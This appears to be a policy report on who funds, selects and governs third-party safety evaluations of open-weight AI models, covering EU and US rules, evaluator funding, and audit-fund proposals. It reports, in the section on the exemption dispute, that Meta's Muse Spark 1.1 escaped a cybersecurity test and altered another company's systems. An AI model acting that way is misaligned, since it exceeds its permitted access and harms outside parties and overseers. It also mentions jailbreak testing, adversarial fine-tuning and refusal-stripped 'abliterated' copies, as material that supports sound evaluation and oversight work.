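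Taxpayers fund the Office's outside safety contracts through the EU's Digital Europe Programme, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). The post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* lists €2 million for hacking risks and €1.8 million each for loss of control and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. FAR.AI's group holds the last of these contracts, which runs for three years. If the group receives the full amount, its three partners and three subcontractors will share €600,000 a year, roughly the price of one or two first-level audits by Brundage and colleagues' estimate.

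The same specialists often work for both regulators and developers. SecureBio, one of FAR.AI's partners, ran biology tests on gpt-oss for OpenAI, and SecureBio (2026) also mentions an earlier contract from CAISI. When the European Commission appoints experts to evaluate a model, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to consider their contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, along with any shared owners, staff or resources. It doesn't have to reject an expert who has such a contract. A strict ban would increase independence, but it might leave too few qualified people in a field this small.

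The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026). It also lets the Commission demand the same access that a developer's employees have. The developer must provide that access, so it bears part of the cost even when the Commission pays the testers. For a released open-weight model, the AI Office can download the weights itself.

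Uninvited auditors can also prompt an official test. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains that anyone can now report a suspected breach through the AI Office's complaint tool. A researcher who found a dangerous ability in a downloaded model could submit the evidence, and the Office could then pay for a fuller investigation.

### EU enforcement up to December 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but kept the open-source exemption and the exception for systemic risk.

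The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 developers received requests, according to *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. The Commission did not publish the full list, so outsiders can't tell which open-weight developers are on it.

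In October the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the AI Office's requests covered "external evaluation", among other subjects, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Office has limited capacity to check the answers. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers began. The chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit.

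The chairs also assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would face the systemic-risk rules, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. If that happens, there may not be enough qualified evaluators, and many more developers could rely on the exception for those that search for one and fail to find one.

### The White House's voluntary review

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, 新华网. On 4 August, officials discussed the framework for these reviews with company executives.

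Ramkumar (2026) described the scope of the White House guidelines in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, citing people familiar with the matter. Only developers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would submit them for testing. American open-weight models were exempt, and Chinese models would not be covered. Companies could refuse, but industry executives thought that would be risky.

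The government does the testing, and the press reports mention no fee. Developers still spend staff time and face delays. OpenAI, for example, held back its latest models while officials finished the framework.

Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. It had still not done so by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right called for its publication, and that open-source developers had largely missed the August preview. Without the text, outsiders can't check whether the exemption still stands or what would end it. 新华网 reports that exempt models might face a review later if their abilities improve sharply, so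 an open-weight developer approaching the frontier can't easily tell whether to plan for a review.

### The dispute over the exemption

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the exemption removed. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he argues that a model can be dangerous in ordinary use whether or not its developer publishes the weights. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 escaped from a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing them should exempt that version from the same testing.

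Reviewing an open-weight model before release can still be useful even though users can strip out its safeguards. The White House programme selects models by their hacking ability, which an evaluator can measure with the safeguards removed. If that ability is dangerous, the review matters more because the safeguards are so easy to remove. MacCarthy gives a weaker reply to the common objection that such reviews are pointless, which is that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it or by training another model on its answers. A closed model's developer, however, can watch for such attempts and cut off the user.

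Another objection is that the government could not enforce a ban on a model that failed. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud service, and that US law can reach both. A ban would drive the model underground and make it unattractive to ordinary companies. MacCarthy concedes that US law has little reach abroad and proposes cooperation with China.

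More than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which defends open models. The signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. They argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. They admit that a developer loses control of the weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many independent researchers will find more faults than a few companies can.

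The letter came out before the August framework and mainly opposes bans and "premature restrictions". MacCarthy also considers a general ban on open models a terrible idea, so the two sides could agree on testing models before release. They would probably disagree about what should happen to a model that fails. The signatories' safety argument depends on researchers having the money to look for faults. The signatories ask policymakers to fund shared evaluation tools and computing for researchers, which would move part of the cost to taxpayers.

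### State laws

California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but the law does not require them to hire any.

Illinois may go further. 虎嗅网 describes an Illinois AI safety law that covers a model's development as well as its release, and mentions annual third-party audits as one of the controls in state legislation. The account doesn't limit the audits to closed models, but it doesn't establish that an open-weight developer would have to buy one.

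Developers can reduce the cost of preparing for these rules by using METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a free template based on the EU Code and SB 53 that includes a section on outside assessors.

### One model, three developers

Suppose a European start-up, a large American company and a Chinese laboratory each train a similar model from scratch with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations and publish the weights worldwide under a permissive licence. All three models exceed the EU's threshold, so each developer loses the open-source exemption unless it successfully contests the classification.

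| Developer | EU | White House programme | US state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| European start-up | Must seek an evaluator if it signs the Code; can ask the AI Office for help | Not covered | Below California's threshold; Illinois unclear |
| Large American company | Must seek an evaluator if it signs, unless an earlier model of its own is similar enough | Exempt | Below California's threshold; Illinois unclear |
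| Chinese laboratory | Must seek an evaluator if it signs; otherwise must show another adequate method | Not covered | Below California's threshold; Illinois unclear |

The start-up could probably afford the evaluation. If Nvidia's H100 chips cost $2 an hour to rent and run at 40% of their top speed, training the model would cost about $70 million. An audit at $300,000 to $600,000 would add less than 1%. A month's delay might hurt more than the fee, especially if a rival releases a similar model first. Most small firms adapt an existing model instead of training their own, and the European Commission wants the vast majority of developers to be able to do so without excessive regulation, according to its *General FAQ*.

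In the US, the American company would probably face more regulation for closed models than for open-weight ones. If this model was among the best at hacking, the government would expect to test it before release if the company kept it closed, but not if the company published the weights.

The EU's duties apply to the Chinese laboratory if it offers the model in Europe, where it would also need a representative. China's rules are unlikely to fill the gap. As of 2025, they covered both open and closed models but focused on matters such as content control and users' rights, according to Özcan and colleagues. In the United States, CAISI might test the model after release at public expense, as it did with GLM-5.2.

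### Enforcement after the weights spread

The EU's strongest powers are most useful before release. The Commission can order urgent measures to keep a model off the market if it finds initial evidence of a breach. But under the Code, the developer can wait until the day of release to give the AI Office its full safety report, including any outside evaluator's findings. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days after release, although the developer must send without delay its reasons for going ahead. For an open-weight model, the Office could therefore receive the full report three weeks after the first downloads.

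In September 2026 a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If the start-up or the American company had skipped its evaluation, the Commission could fine it and order it to stop distributing the weights. The Chinese laboratory would be harder to punish if it had few assets or customers in Europe. In all three cases, people who already had copies could keep using them.

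Regulatory pressure on hosting companies would still reduce a model's use. Few people own the hardware to run a model the size of Kimi K3, so most would have to rent a machine or use a hosted copy. But a customer who rents a machine can load a private copy of the weights, and the cloud company may not know which model is running. Smaller models such as gpt-oss-20b are even harder to control because users can run them on their own hardware.

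## Which open-weight models are tested and which are not

Few laws require anyone to pay for an outside test of an open-weight model, so whoever has the money and the computers largely decides which models are tested. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation practices the paper proposed, and most met none.

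### Tests designed for open weights

Paskov and colleagues call their approach proportional evaluation and number its four practices PE1 to PE4. They argue that existing methods, designed largely for closed models, don't account for risks specific to open weights. Most of the 37 model families, so at least 19, met none of the practices, and at most 17 met one to three.

The exception is probably gpt-oss. In March 2026, it was the only frontier open-weight model that Stephen Casper of MIT and colleagues knew had gone through adversarial fine-tuning before release. Casper co-wrote both works, so they are not fully independent.

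A framework from Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, and the social enterprise Concordia AI describes what tests for open weights can involve. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, want developers to consider the whole range of models that other people could make from the weights. They recommend three kinds of work:

- Tamper with the model, for example by fine-tuning it or editing its weights, to learn what an attacker could get out of it.
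- Compare the result with what people can already obtain from other models and tools.
- Test again whenever the training data, the model's tools or the method of release changes.

Tests that only prompt the finished model set a lower bound on what an attacker could do with it. Testers can get a better estimate of the upper limit by tampering with the model.

Some of the other 36 well-known families had outside tests but still fell short of RAND's four practices. For example, METR tested DeepSeek-R1 and CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, both released in 2025. RAND's result still weakens a common argument for open weights, which Microsoft made in its open letter of July 2026, that they let a broad community examine models, find their weaknesses and improve them. Open weights do allow this, but few people seem to have paid for the most demanding tests.

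### Who funds the tests that developers cite

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, collected 75 public system cards, in which developers describe a model and its safety tests. It traced all 519 evaluations cited in the cards to the organisations that ran them and those organisations' funders.

Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves, leaving about 166 outside evaluations, or roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some of them take money from the developers they help to evaluate. The other funding comes largely from a small group of charities, companies and governments. It is significantly more concentrated than it would be if funders and evaluators were paired at random. The analysis covers only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose.

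The 68% covers frontier models in general, and the figure for open-weight models alone could be higher or lower. Outsiders can test an open-weight model uninvited after its release, but their results come too late for the developer's card. GLM-5.2, for example, had been out for 22 days when CAISI finished assessing it. A count based on cards therefore misses more of the outside work on open models than on closed ones. But some open-weight developers publish few safety tests of any kind.

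The evaluators are also few. Brundage and colleagues name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of specialised private evaluators, which often focus on particular risks, alongside a small number of government agencies. With so few funders and testers, a model can go untested without anyone deciding to exclude it, perhaps because its risks are not the ones these organisations study.

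### Designing a test and controlling what it runs on

Adan and colleagues examined who holds power over an evaluation. They studied twelve African projects from November 2022 to December 2025, chosen from more than 200 candidate sources, and three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes.

They distinguish two kinds of control. Design authority means deciding what counts as harm, which tasks to set, how to score the answers and who leads the analysis. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, money and model access that a test needs. The table shows the four combinations they found.

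| Arrangement | Who designs the test | Who controls the resources | African projects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, sometimes with local input | Outsiders | 4 | Kenya's institute wrote tasks that Singapore's institute ran |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Outsiders, or no computing used | 5 | The African research community Masakhane tested models through companies' services |
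| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least partly | 3 | South African universities used their own computers and paid for cloud services |
| Execution without design | Outsiders | The evaluator | 0 | The EU AI Office ran hacking tests that others had designed |

No African team achieved more than partial independence through design authority alone. Only two projects reached high independence, and both teams also controlled their resources. One was SAfriSenti, the South African project in the table, which studied sentiment in tweets with volunteer annotators and no dedicated funding. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between resources and independence is partly built into their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for a statistical result.

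Lack of money doesn't fully explain who ran the models in the joint tests. For the July 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the lead institutes ran the tests and controlled the scoring. Canada is much richer than Kenya, but it has no recorded model runs either. Both countries may have chosen to specialise in other work, and the published reports may leave out some of what they did.

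Control over resources can also determine which models get tested. In a November 2024 pilot, the lead institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1 405B. In the February 2025 test, Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, and Kenya had no part in choosing them. Kenya would have needed hardware to test a different one itself. At two bytes per parameter, Gemma 2 27B takes up about 54 gigabytes and fits on one large data-centre chip. Llama-3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, too much for a machine with eight 80-gigabyte chips. An institute with one such machine can test many small models but not the largest ones, unless it compresses them or pays a host to run them.

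Better hardware would not solve everything. One of the twelve projects, a Spanish-led study of fetal ultrasound, ran on a single consumer graphics card, but the African hospitals that supplied scans had no recorded part in its design or analysis.

Free credits may also influence which models get tested. Masakhane's benchmark, Uhura, tested closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI gave the team free credits and employed several of its members. Rabanser and colleagues tested the reliability of models from three companies, two of which had supplied credits. The researchers may have chosen the models first and then asked for credits, so the pattern is only suggestive. Developers of open-weight models can offer similar help. IrokoBench, another African benchmark, had five short-term sources of support, including Google's academic programme for Gemma.

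### How the payers chose

The organisations in the cases so far had very different reasons for testing the models they did.

| Who chose the models | Open-weight models tested | Stated or apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | Its own release |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 | Likely to lead open-weight models at hacking |
| CAISI | DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models | Mandate to assess adversaries' AI |
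| Ubicloud and Superagent | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Nemotron 3 Ultra | Relevant to selling hosting and guardrails |
| Agarwal | Kimi K3 | To complement a government test |
| Joint-test leads | Llama-3.1 405B, Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Probably to improve testing methods |

These separate choices led to a lot of overlap. At least six groups tested DeepSeek V4 Pro: CAISI, UK AISI, Superagent, Struppek and colleagues, Neo Research and Agarwal. Some of the repetition was useful, because Agarwal's favourable jailbreak result would have been misleading on its own. But another test of V4 Pro would probably be less informative than testing a model that no group has examined yet.

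The cases are not a random sample. Tests of famous models get more press coverage and are easier to find, so the cases may overstate how much a model's fame affects whether it is tested.

### Fame, capability and country of origin

Government testers do not always focus on the most widely used open-weight models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, of the 2026 papers that used a single family of language models, 22.0% used Alibaba's Qwen, 8.6% used Meta's Llama and 0.8% used Mistral. CAISI and UK AISI, however, mainly reported on DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. CAISI also reported fully on Kimi K2 Thinking but not on gpt-oss, which has been downloaded far more.

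Judging by these figures, how widely a model is used seems to be a poor predictor of whether governments test it, though scientists may prefer different models from businesses or criminals. Publicity may matter more to small testers, because people are more likely to read about a test of a model already in the news.

There is a good argument for giving more weight to how widely a model is used. Tse and colleagues note that when many products share one base model, a flaw in it can cause all of them to fail at once. The developer of an open-weight model also has to rely on others to install a repaired version. A less capable model used in thousands of products may therefore deserve an audit more than a highly capable one that few people can afford to run.

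Capability better explains which models governments test, since UK AISI selected for it and CAISI has also tested models at or near the top. But readers may assume that results for the most capable models apply to all open-weight models. The headline of Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives that impression, although the article makes clear that UK AISI's finding concerned the most capable ones.

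Most of the leading open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese, so it is hard to tell whether models are tested because of their capability or their country of origin. CAISI's mandate, which treats adversaries' systems separately, is the best evidence that nationality matters on its own. The lack of a full CAISI report on gpt-oss is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had already tested that model extensively.

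Other payers have shown no such preference. The three open-weight models known to have been included in the joint tests came from two American companies and a French one. Ubicloud's comparison included an American model, Nvidia's Nemotron.

The US government might not test an American start-up's open-weight model. CAISI's published assessments concentrate on Chinese models, and the White House's voluntary review excludes open-weight ones. MacCarthy gives Reflection AI as an example of a start-up whose models would be excluded. Unless such a company pays for its own outside test, it may have to wait for a donor to fund one or a volunteer to run one.

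### Languages other than English

Language has more effect on which parts of a model's behaviour people check than on which models they choose. In the February 2025 joint test, results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points between Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, so an auditor can't assume that one model's results in Kiswahili hold for another. The models sometimes gave part of the harmful instructions after adding a disclaimer.

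Computing is a small part of the cost of such a test. The exercise averaged about 600 prompts per language, which gives 1,200 answers for two models. If a speaker needs two minutes to judge each answer, one language takes 40 hours.

Using another AI model as the judge would be cheaper but less reliable. In that exercise, the AI judge's verdicts differed from people's in over 5% of cases for six of the ten languages. The rate was 15.0% for Telugu and 18.9% for Japanese, so the problem is not confined to languages with few speakers or little money. In the July 2025 test of agents, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41% depending on the scoring model, and was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili for most types of risk. No institute from India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, took part in the exercise.

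Masakhane's AfroBench covers 64 African languages and has a smaller version that costs less to run, but it measures how well models perform ordinary tasks, not whether they refuse dangerous requests. Governments and donors who want safety tests in those languages will need to pay local speakers to write and judge them, preferably for longer than a single project. Kenya's institute already has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record that it has its own computing resources.

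### Altered copies

Altered copies of a model get even less outside testing than obscure originals. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) counts about 7,000 models on Hugging Face fine-tuned specifically to remove safeguards. Anyone can find them by searching for "uncensored" or "abliterated", the latter meaning that someone has edited out the model's refusals. Safety properties do not automatically carry over to these copies, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out, so a test of the original doesn't show how safe they are. The cases so far include no outside test of such a copy.

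Ten attempts at UK AISI's simulated network attack cost $11.90 to $460, so testing all 7,000 copies individually would cost between about $83,000 and $3.2 million, and an auditor would also have to host most of them privately. Testing a random sample of 100 would cost between $1,190 and $46,000 before hosting, and would show, to within about ten percentage points, what share of the copies could reach a given stage of the attack.

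Adversarial fine-tuning of the original is often a better use of the money, because one thorough test can stand in for tests of many copies. But someone with specialised data might add an ability that the auditor never tried to produce, and then publish the result. Tse and colleagues warn that people with little skill can download a copy that a professional team has already altered, instead of making difficult changes themselves. The most popular altered copies should therefore be tested separately.

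### The case for starting with the most capable models

Testers may be right to test the most capable models first. If two models are equally easy to get and run, and one is better at every dangerous task, an attacker has no reason to choose the weaker one. Releasing the weaker model then adds little risk, and money spent testing it for those dangers is largely wasted. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, this is a strong reason for UK AISI's approach.

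Tse and colleagues' framework similarly recommends third-party audits and the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, standard tests for models that match them, and lighter checks for those well below. Z.ai has a commercial interest in where these thresholds are set. UK AISI estimates that even the leading open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking, so a strict reading of the framework would require few or no third-party audits.

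However, the same framework calls worst-case testing necessary before any frontier open-weight release. It also argues that open models should count as dangerous at a lower capability level than closed ones, because developers can't control who uses them. Z.ai followed some of this advice with GLM-5.3. It let selected security partners test the model before opening access more widely, and published the weights last.

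Ranking by capability also has several weaknesses as a method of selection:

- **Hardware:** Kimi K3 needs a machine that costs about $72 an hour to rent, while gpt-oss-20b runs on a good laptop. Testers should therefore examine the best model of each size as well as the best overall.
- **Hidden faults:** A backdoor or a doctored file can affect any model, and a clean result for the most capable one says nothing about the rest.
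- **Local conditions:** Tse and colleagues argue that the same model can be an acceptable risk in one society and an unacceptable one in another with weaker defences. A ranking based on English-language hacking tests can't detect this.

The rival explanation also accounts better for which models get tested than for how thoroughly they are tested. The 37 families in RAND's review probably included many weak models that needed only light checks. But even among leading models, gpt-oss was the only one Casper and colleagues knew of that had undergone adversarial fine-tuning before release. CAISI and UK AISI did not do this kind of testing on GLM-5.2 either.

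Finding the most capable models also requires some testing of the others. A first round could run both of UK AISI's sets of hacking tests on one model from each of the 37 families. This would cost at most about $32,000 in computing if every family cost as much to run as GLM-5.2. That is roughly a tenth of Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate for a first-level audit of a single company, though it excludes staff costs.

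## Proposals to separate the auditor's pay from the developer

When a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, because it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them a top rating. Several reformers want a common fund or an insurer to pay AI auditors instead. The best evidence that such a change can work comes from pollution audits in India.

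### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit, usually by a private firm that the factory hires. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, into the new system, which had four parts:

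- **Assignment:** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Payment:** A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit. Plants in the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than it cost to take and analyse the samples properly.
- **Rechecks:** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
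- **Bonus:** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, while rechecks found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the new system.

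The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network, J-PAL, gives this as 28%. But the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit. The size of the average reduction also depends on a few very dirty plants in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

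Gujarat adopted random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. Plants now pay the fee themselves, and software picks the auditor. J-PAL's summary doesn't report how accurate the audits have been since then.

### What the experiment shows about pay

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool, because all the treated plants got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they expected the parts to depend on one another. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still accept a bribe if there were no rechecks, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

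The only clue about the effect of pay is that reported pollution at the treated plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. The researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. The jump is also better evidence about rewarding accuracy than about who provides the money. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for the package but weak evidence for a pooled fund on its own.

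Rechecks would be easier to arrange for open-weight AI models than for closed ones, because they don't need the developer's permission. But a pollution reading has a legal limit and a standard method, whereas an AI model's score can change with the prompt, the scaffold and the number of tokens, so two honest evaluators can disagree. Many of Gujarat's auditors apparently invented results, but none of the AI evaluators in the cases so far is known to have done so. A narrow scope or a softened conclusion seems more likely, and repeating the test would not reveal either.

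Random assignment would also be harder for AI audits. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, all doing much the same job. AI has few specialised evaluators, and an expert in biology can't replace one in hacking. Gujarat's plants cleaned up because their regulator could punish them, but a developer with little business in the country that orders the audit has much less to fear.

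### The proposed AI Assessment Fund

In a July 2025 article for Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a pooled fund that would choose and pay the assessors of AI models. Leading AI companies would join voluntarily and pay into it, and charities could add money. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors, rotate them after a set period with one company, and give them a protected way to report interference. Tlaie was then a fellow at SaferAI, which tests models and could benefit from such a fund.

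Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put leading companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute $9.5 million to $50 million. They consider that similar to what large American companies pay for a financial audit.

Spending has risen sharply since then. In February 2026, Amazon planned to spend $200 billion that year, according to Angelo (2026). Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) put the combined plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at around $650 billion. In May, Ehsan's *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (2026) put the total at about $700 billion. By October, the plans Fortune reported for the four companies added up to about $740 billion.

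| Capital spending | Amount | Contribution at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest figure in the proposal | $19 billion | $9.5 million |
| Highest figure in the proposal | $100 billion | $50 million |
| Amazon, 2026 plan as of February | $200 billion | $100 million |
| Four companies, 2026 plans as of May | $700 billion | $350 million |
| Four companies, 2026 plans as of October | $740 billion | $370 million |

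The 2026 figures overstate what the fund would collect, because they cover all four companies' capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses and other things besides developing general-purpose models. But even if only a tenth of the $700 billion counted, the fund would receive $35 million a year. That would pay for roughly 60 to 115 first-level audits at the $300,000 to $600,000 each that Brundage and colleagues estimate. One such audit for each of the 37 open-weight families in RAND's review would cost $11 million to $22 million in total.

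A shortage of evaluators might limit the fund sooner than a shortage of money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised safety evaluators, including government institutes, have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. The fund would probably have to spend some of its early income on training.

Capital spending is also a poor measure of the size of a developer that rents its computers, since rent is normally a running cost. Even if the fund counted rent, a start-up that spent $70 million on computing to train a model would owe $35,000, less than an eighth of the price of the cheapest first-level audit. Large companies would have to pay for most of the testing of small developers' models.

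### The existing AI Safety Fund

Koivula and Tlaie suggest building on the AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the fund at more than $10 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn contributed. The proposed levy would raise $350 million a year, about 35 times what the fund has received in total.

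The AI Safety Fund gives grants for research and does not commission audits of particular models. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who shared more than $5 million in a round announced in December 2025. They include Apollo Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio. Their projects include tests of AI agents and automated red-teaming for biology, which may give auditors better tools.

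The fund's governance also became less independent. The nonprofit Meridian Institute ran it at first, an arrangement Koivula and Tlaie cite as a precedent. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, which the four contributing companies founded, took over. This is less of a problem for research grants than it would be for audits, because if the Forum chose auditors for its members' models, the companies would again be choosing their own auditors, though jointly.

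An irrevocable trust can protect a voluntary fund from some of this pressure. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta put $130 million into such a trust to run its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta can't take the money back, but the board still depends on Meta to add more.

### A compulsory fund

Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to make companies pay for evaluations. A public or private oversight body would decide which evaluators qualify. A separately governed administrator would collect fees from companies on a sliding scale, then assign and pay an evaluator for each job. Evaluators would submit test plans, and the administrator would compare prices only among the plans that were technically good enough. The company could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest or the wrong skills, but could not pick a replacement.

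The fund would pay the evaluator for each agreed stage of work it completed, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, like the rechecks in Gujarat. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block these tests.

The American precedents that Kalkar and colleagues cite support only part of this design. Public companies fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises their auditors, but each company still hires its own auditor. Drug companies pay fees for the government's review of their trial results. Neither system uses a fund to hire private auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly. Gujarat's later reform is a closer precedent, although its audits are much simpler.

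The proposal's four writers are all affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in more money for evaluators. They report that Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, so demand for evaluators will probably grow anyway.

### Safeguards while developers still pay

Brundage and colleagues propose protections that could start before anyone sets up a fund. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to AI companies, and a lead auditor could not own shares in a company they audit. People would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Standard contract terms would prevent developers from shopping around for an auditor who accepted less access or more secrecy.

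The field is small, so Brundage and colleagues allow some flexibility. For example, a recent employee of a developer could work on a narrow technical question as a subcontractor, but not lead the audit. They also don't want auditors to get much of their income from one client. Other professions often limit each client's share to 10% or 15% of annual fees, which Brundage and colleagues think may be too strict for frontier AI. With a 15% limit, an evaluator that earned $2 million a year could accept at most $300,000 from one developer, the lowest estimate for a first-level audit. A strict limit could therefore exclude small evaluators and leave the work to large accountancy firms.

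Standard terms matter most before the weights are public. They could have prevented OpenAI from requiring its approval before METR published an account of the gpt-oss review. After release, disclosing who paid for an audit is still important because the payer may be a rival or a hosting company.

Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of payment: insurers, business customers, a pool run by a regulator, an industry levy or a mixture of these. They don't yet recommend any of them because there is little evidence about which works best, but they want progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

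### Insurers as payers

Brundage and colleagues focus particularly on insurers, arguing that an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. Fortune (2026) reports that AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents, has donated to Brundage's institute, AVERI. Two of the paper's many contributors work for AIUC. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose interests of this kind, though these ties don't make their argument about insurers wrong.

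*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) goes further and proposes requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer could assess a developer itself or hire an outside evaluator. The insurer would lose money on claims if it charged too little and lose the client if it charged too much. Weil points out that fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, when it began in 1894, because they paid for fires caused by faulty wiring.

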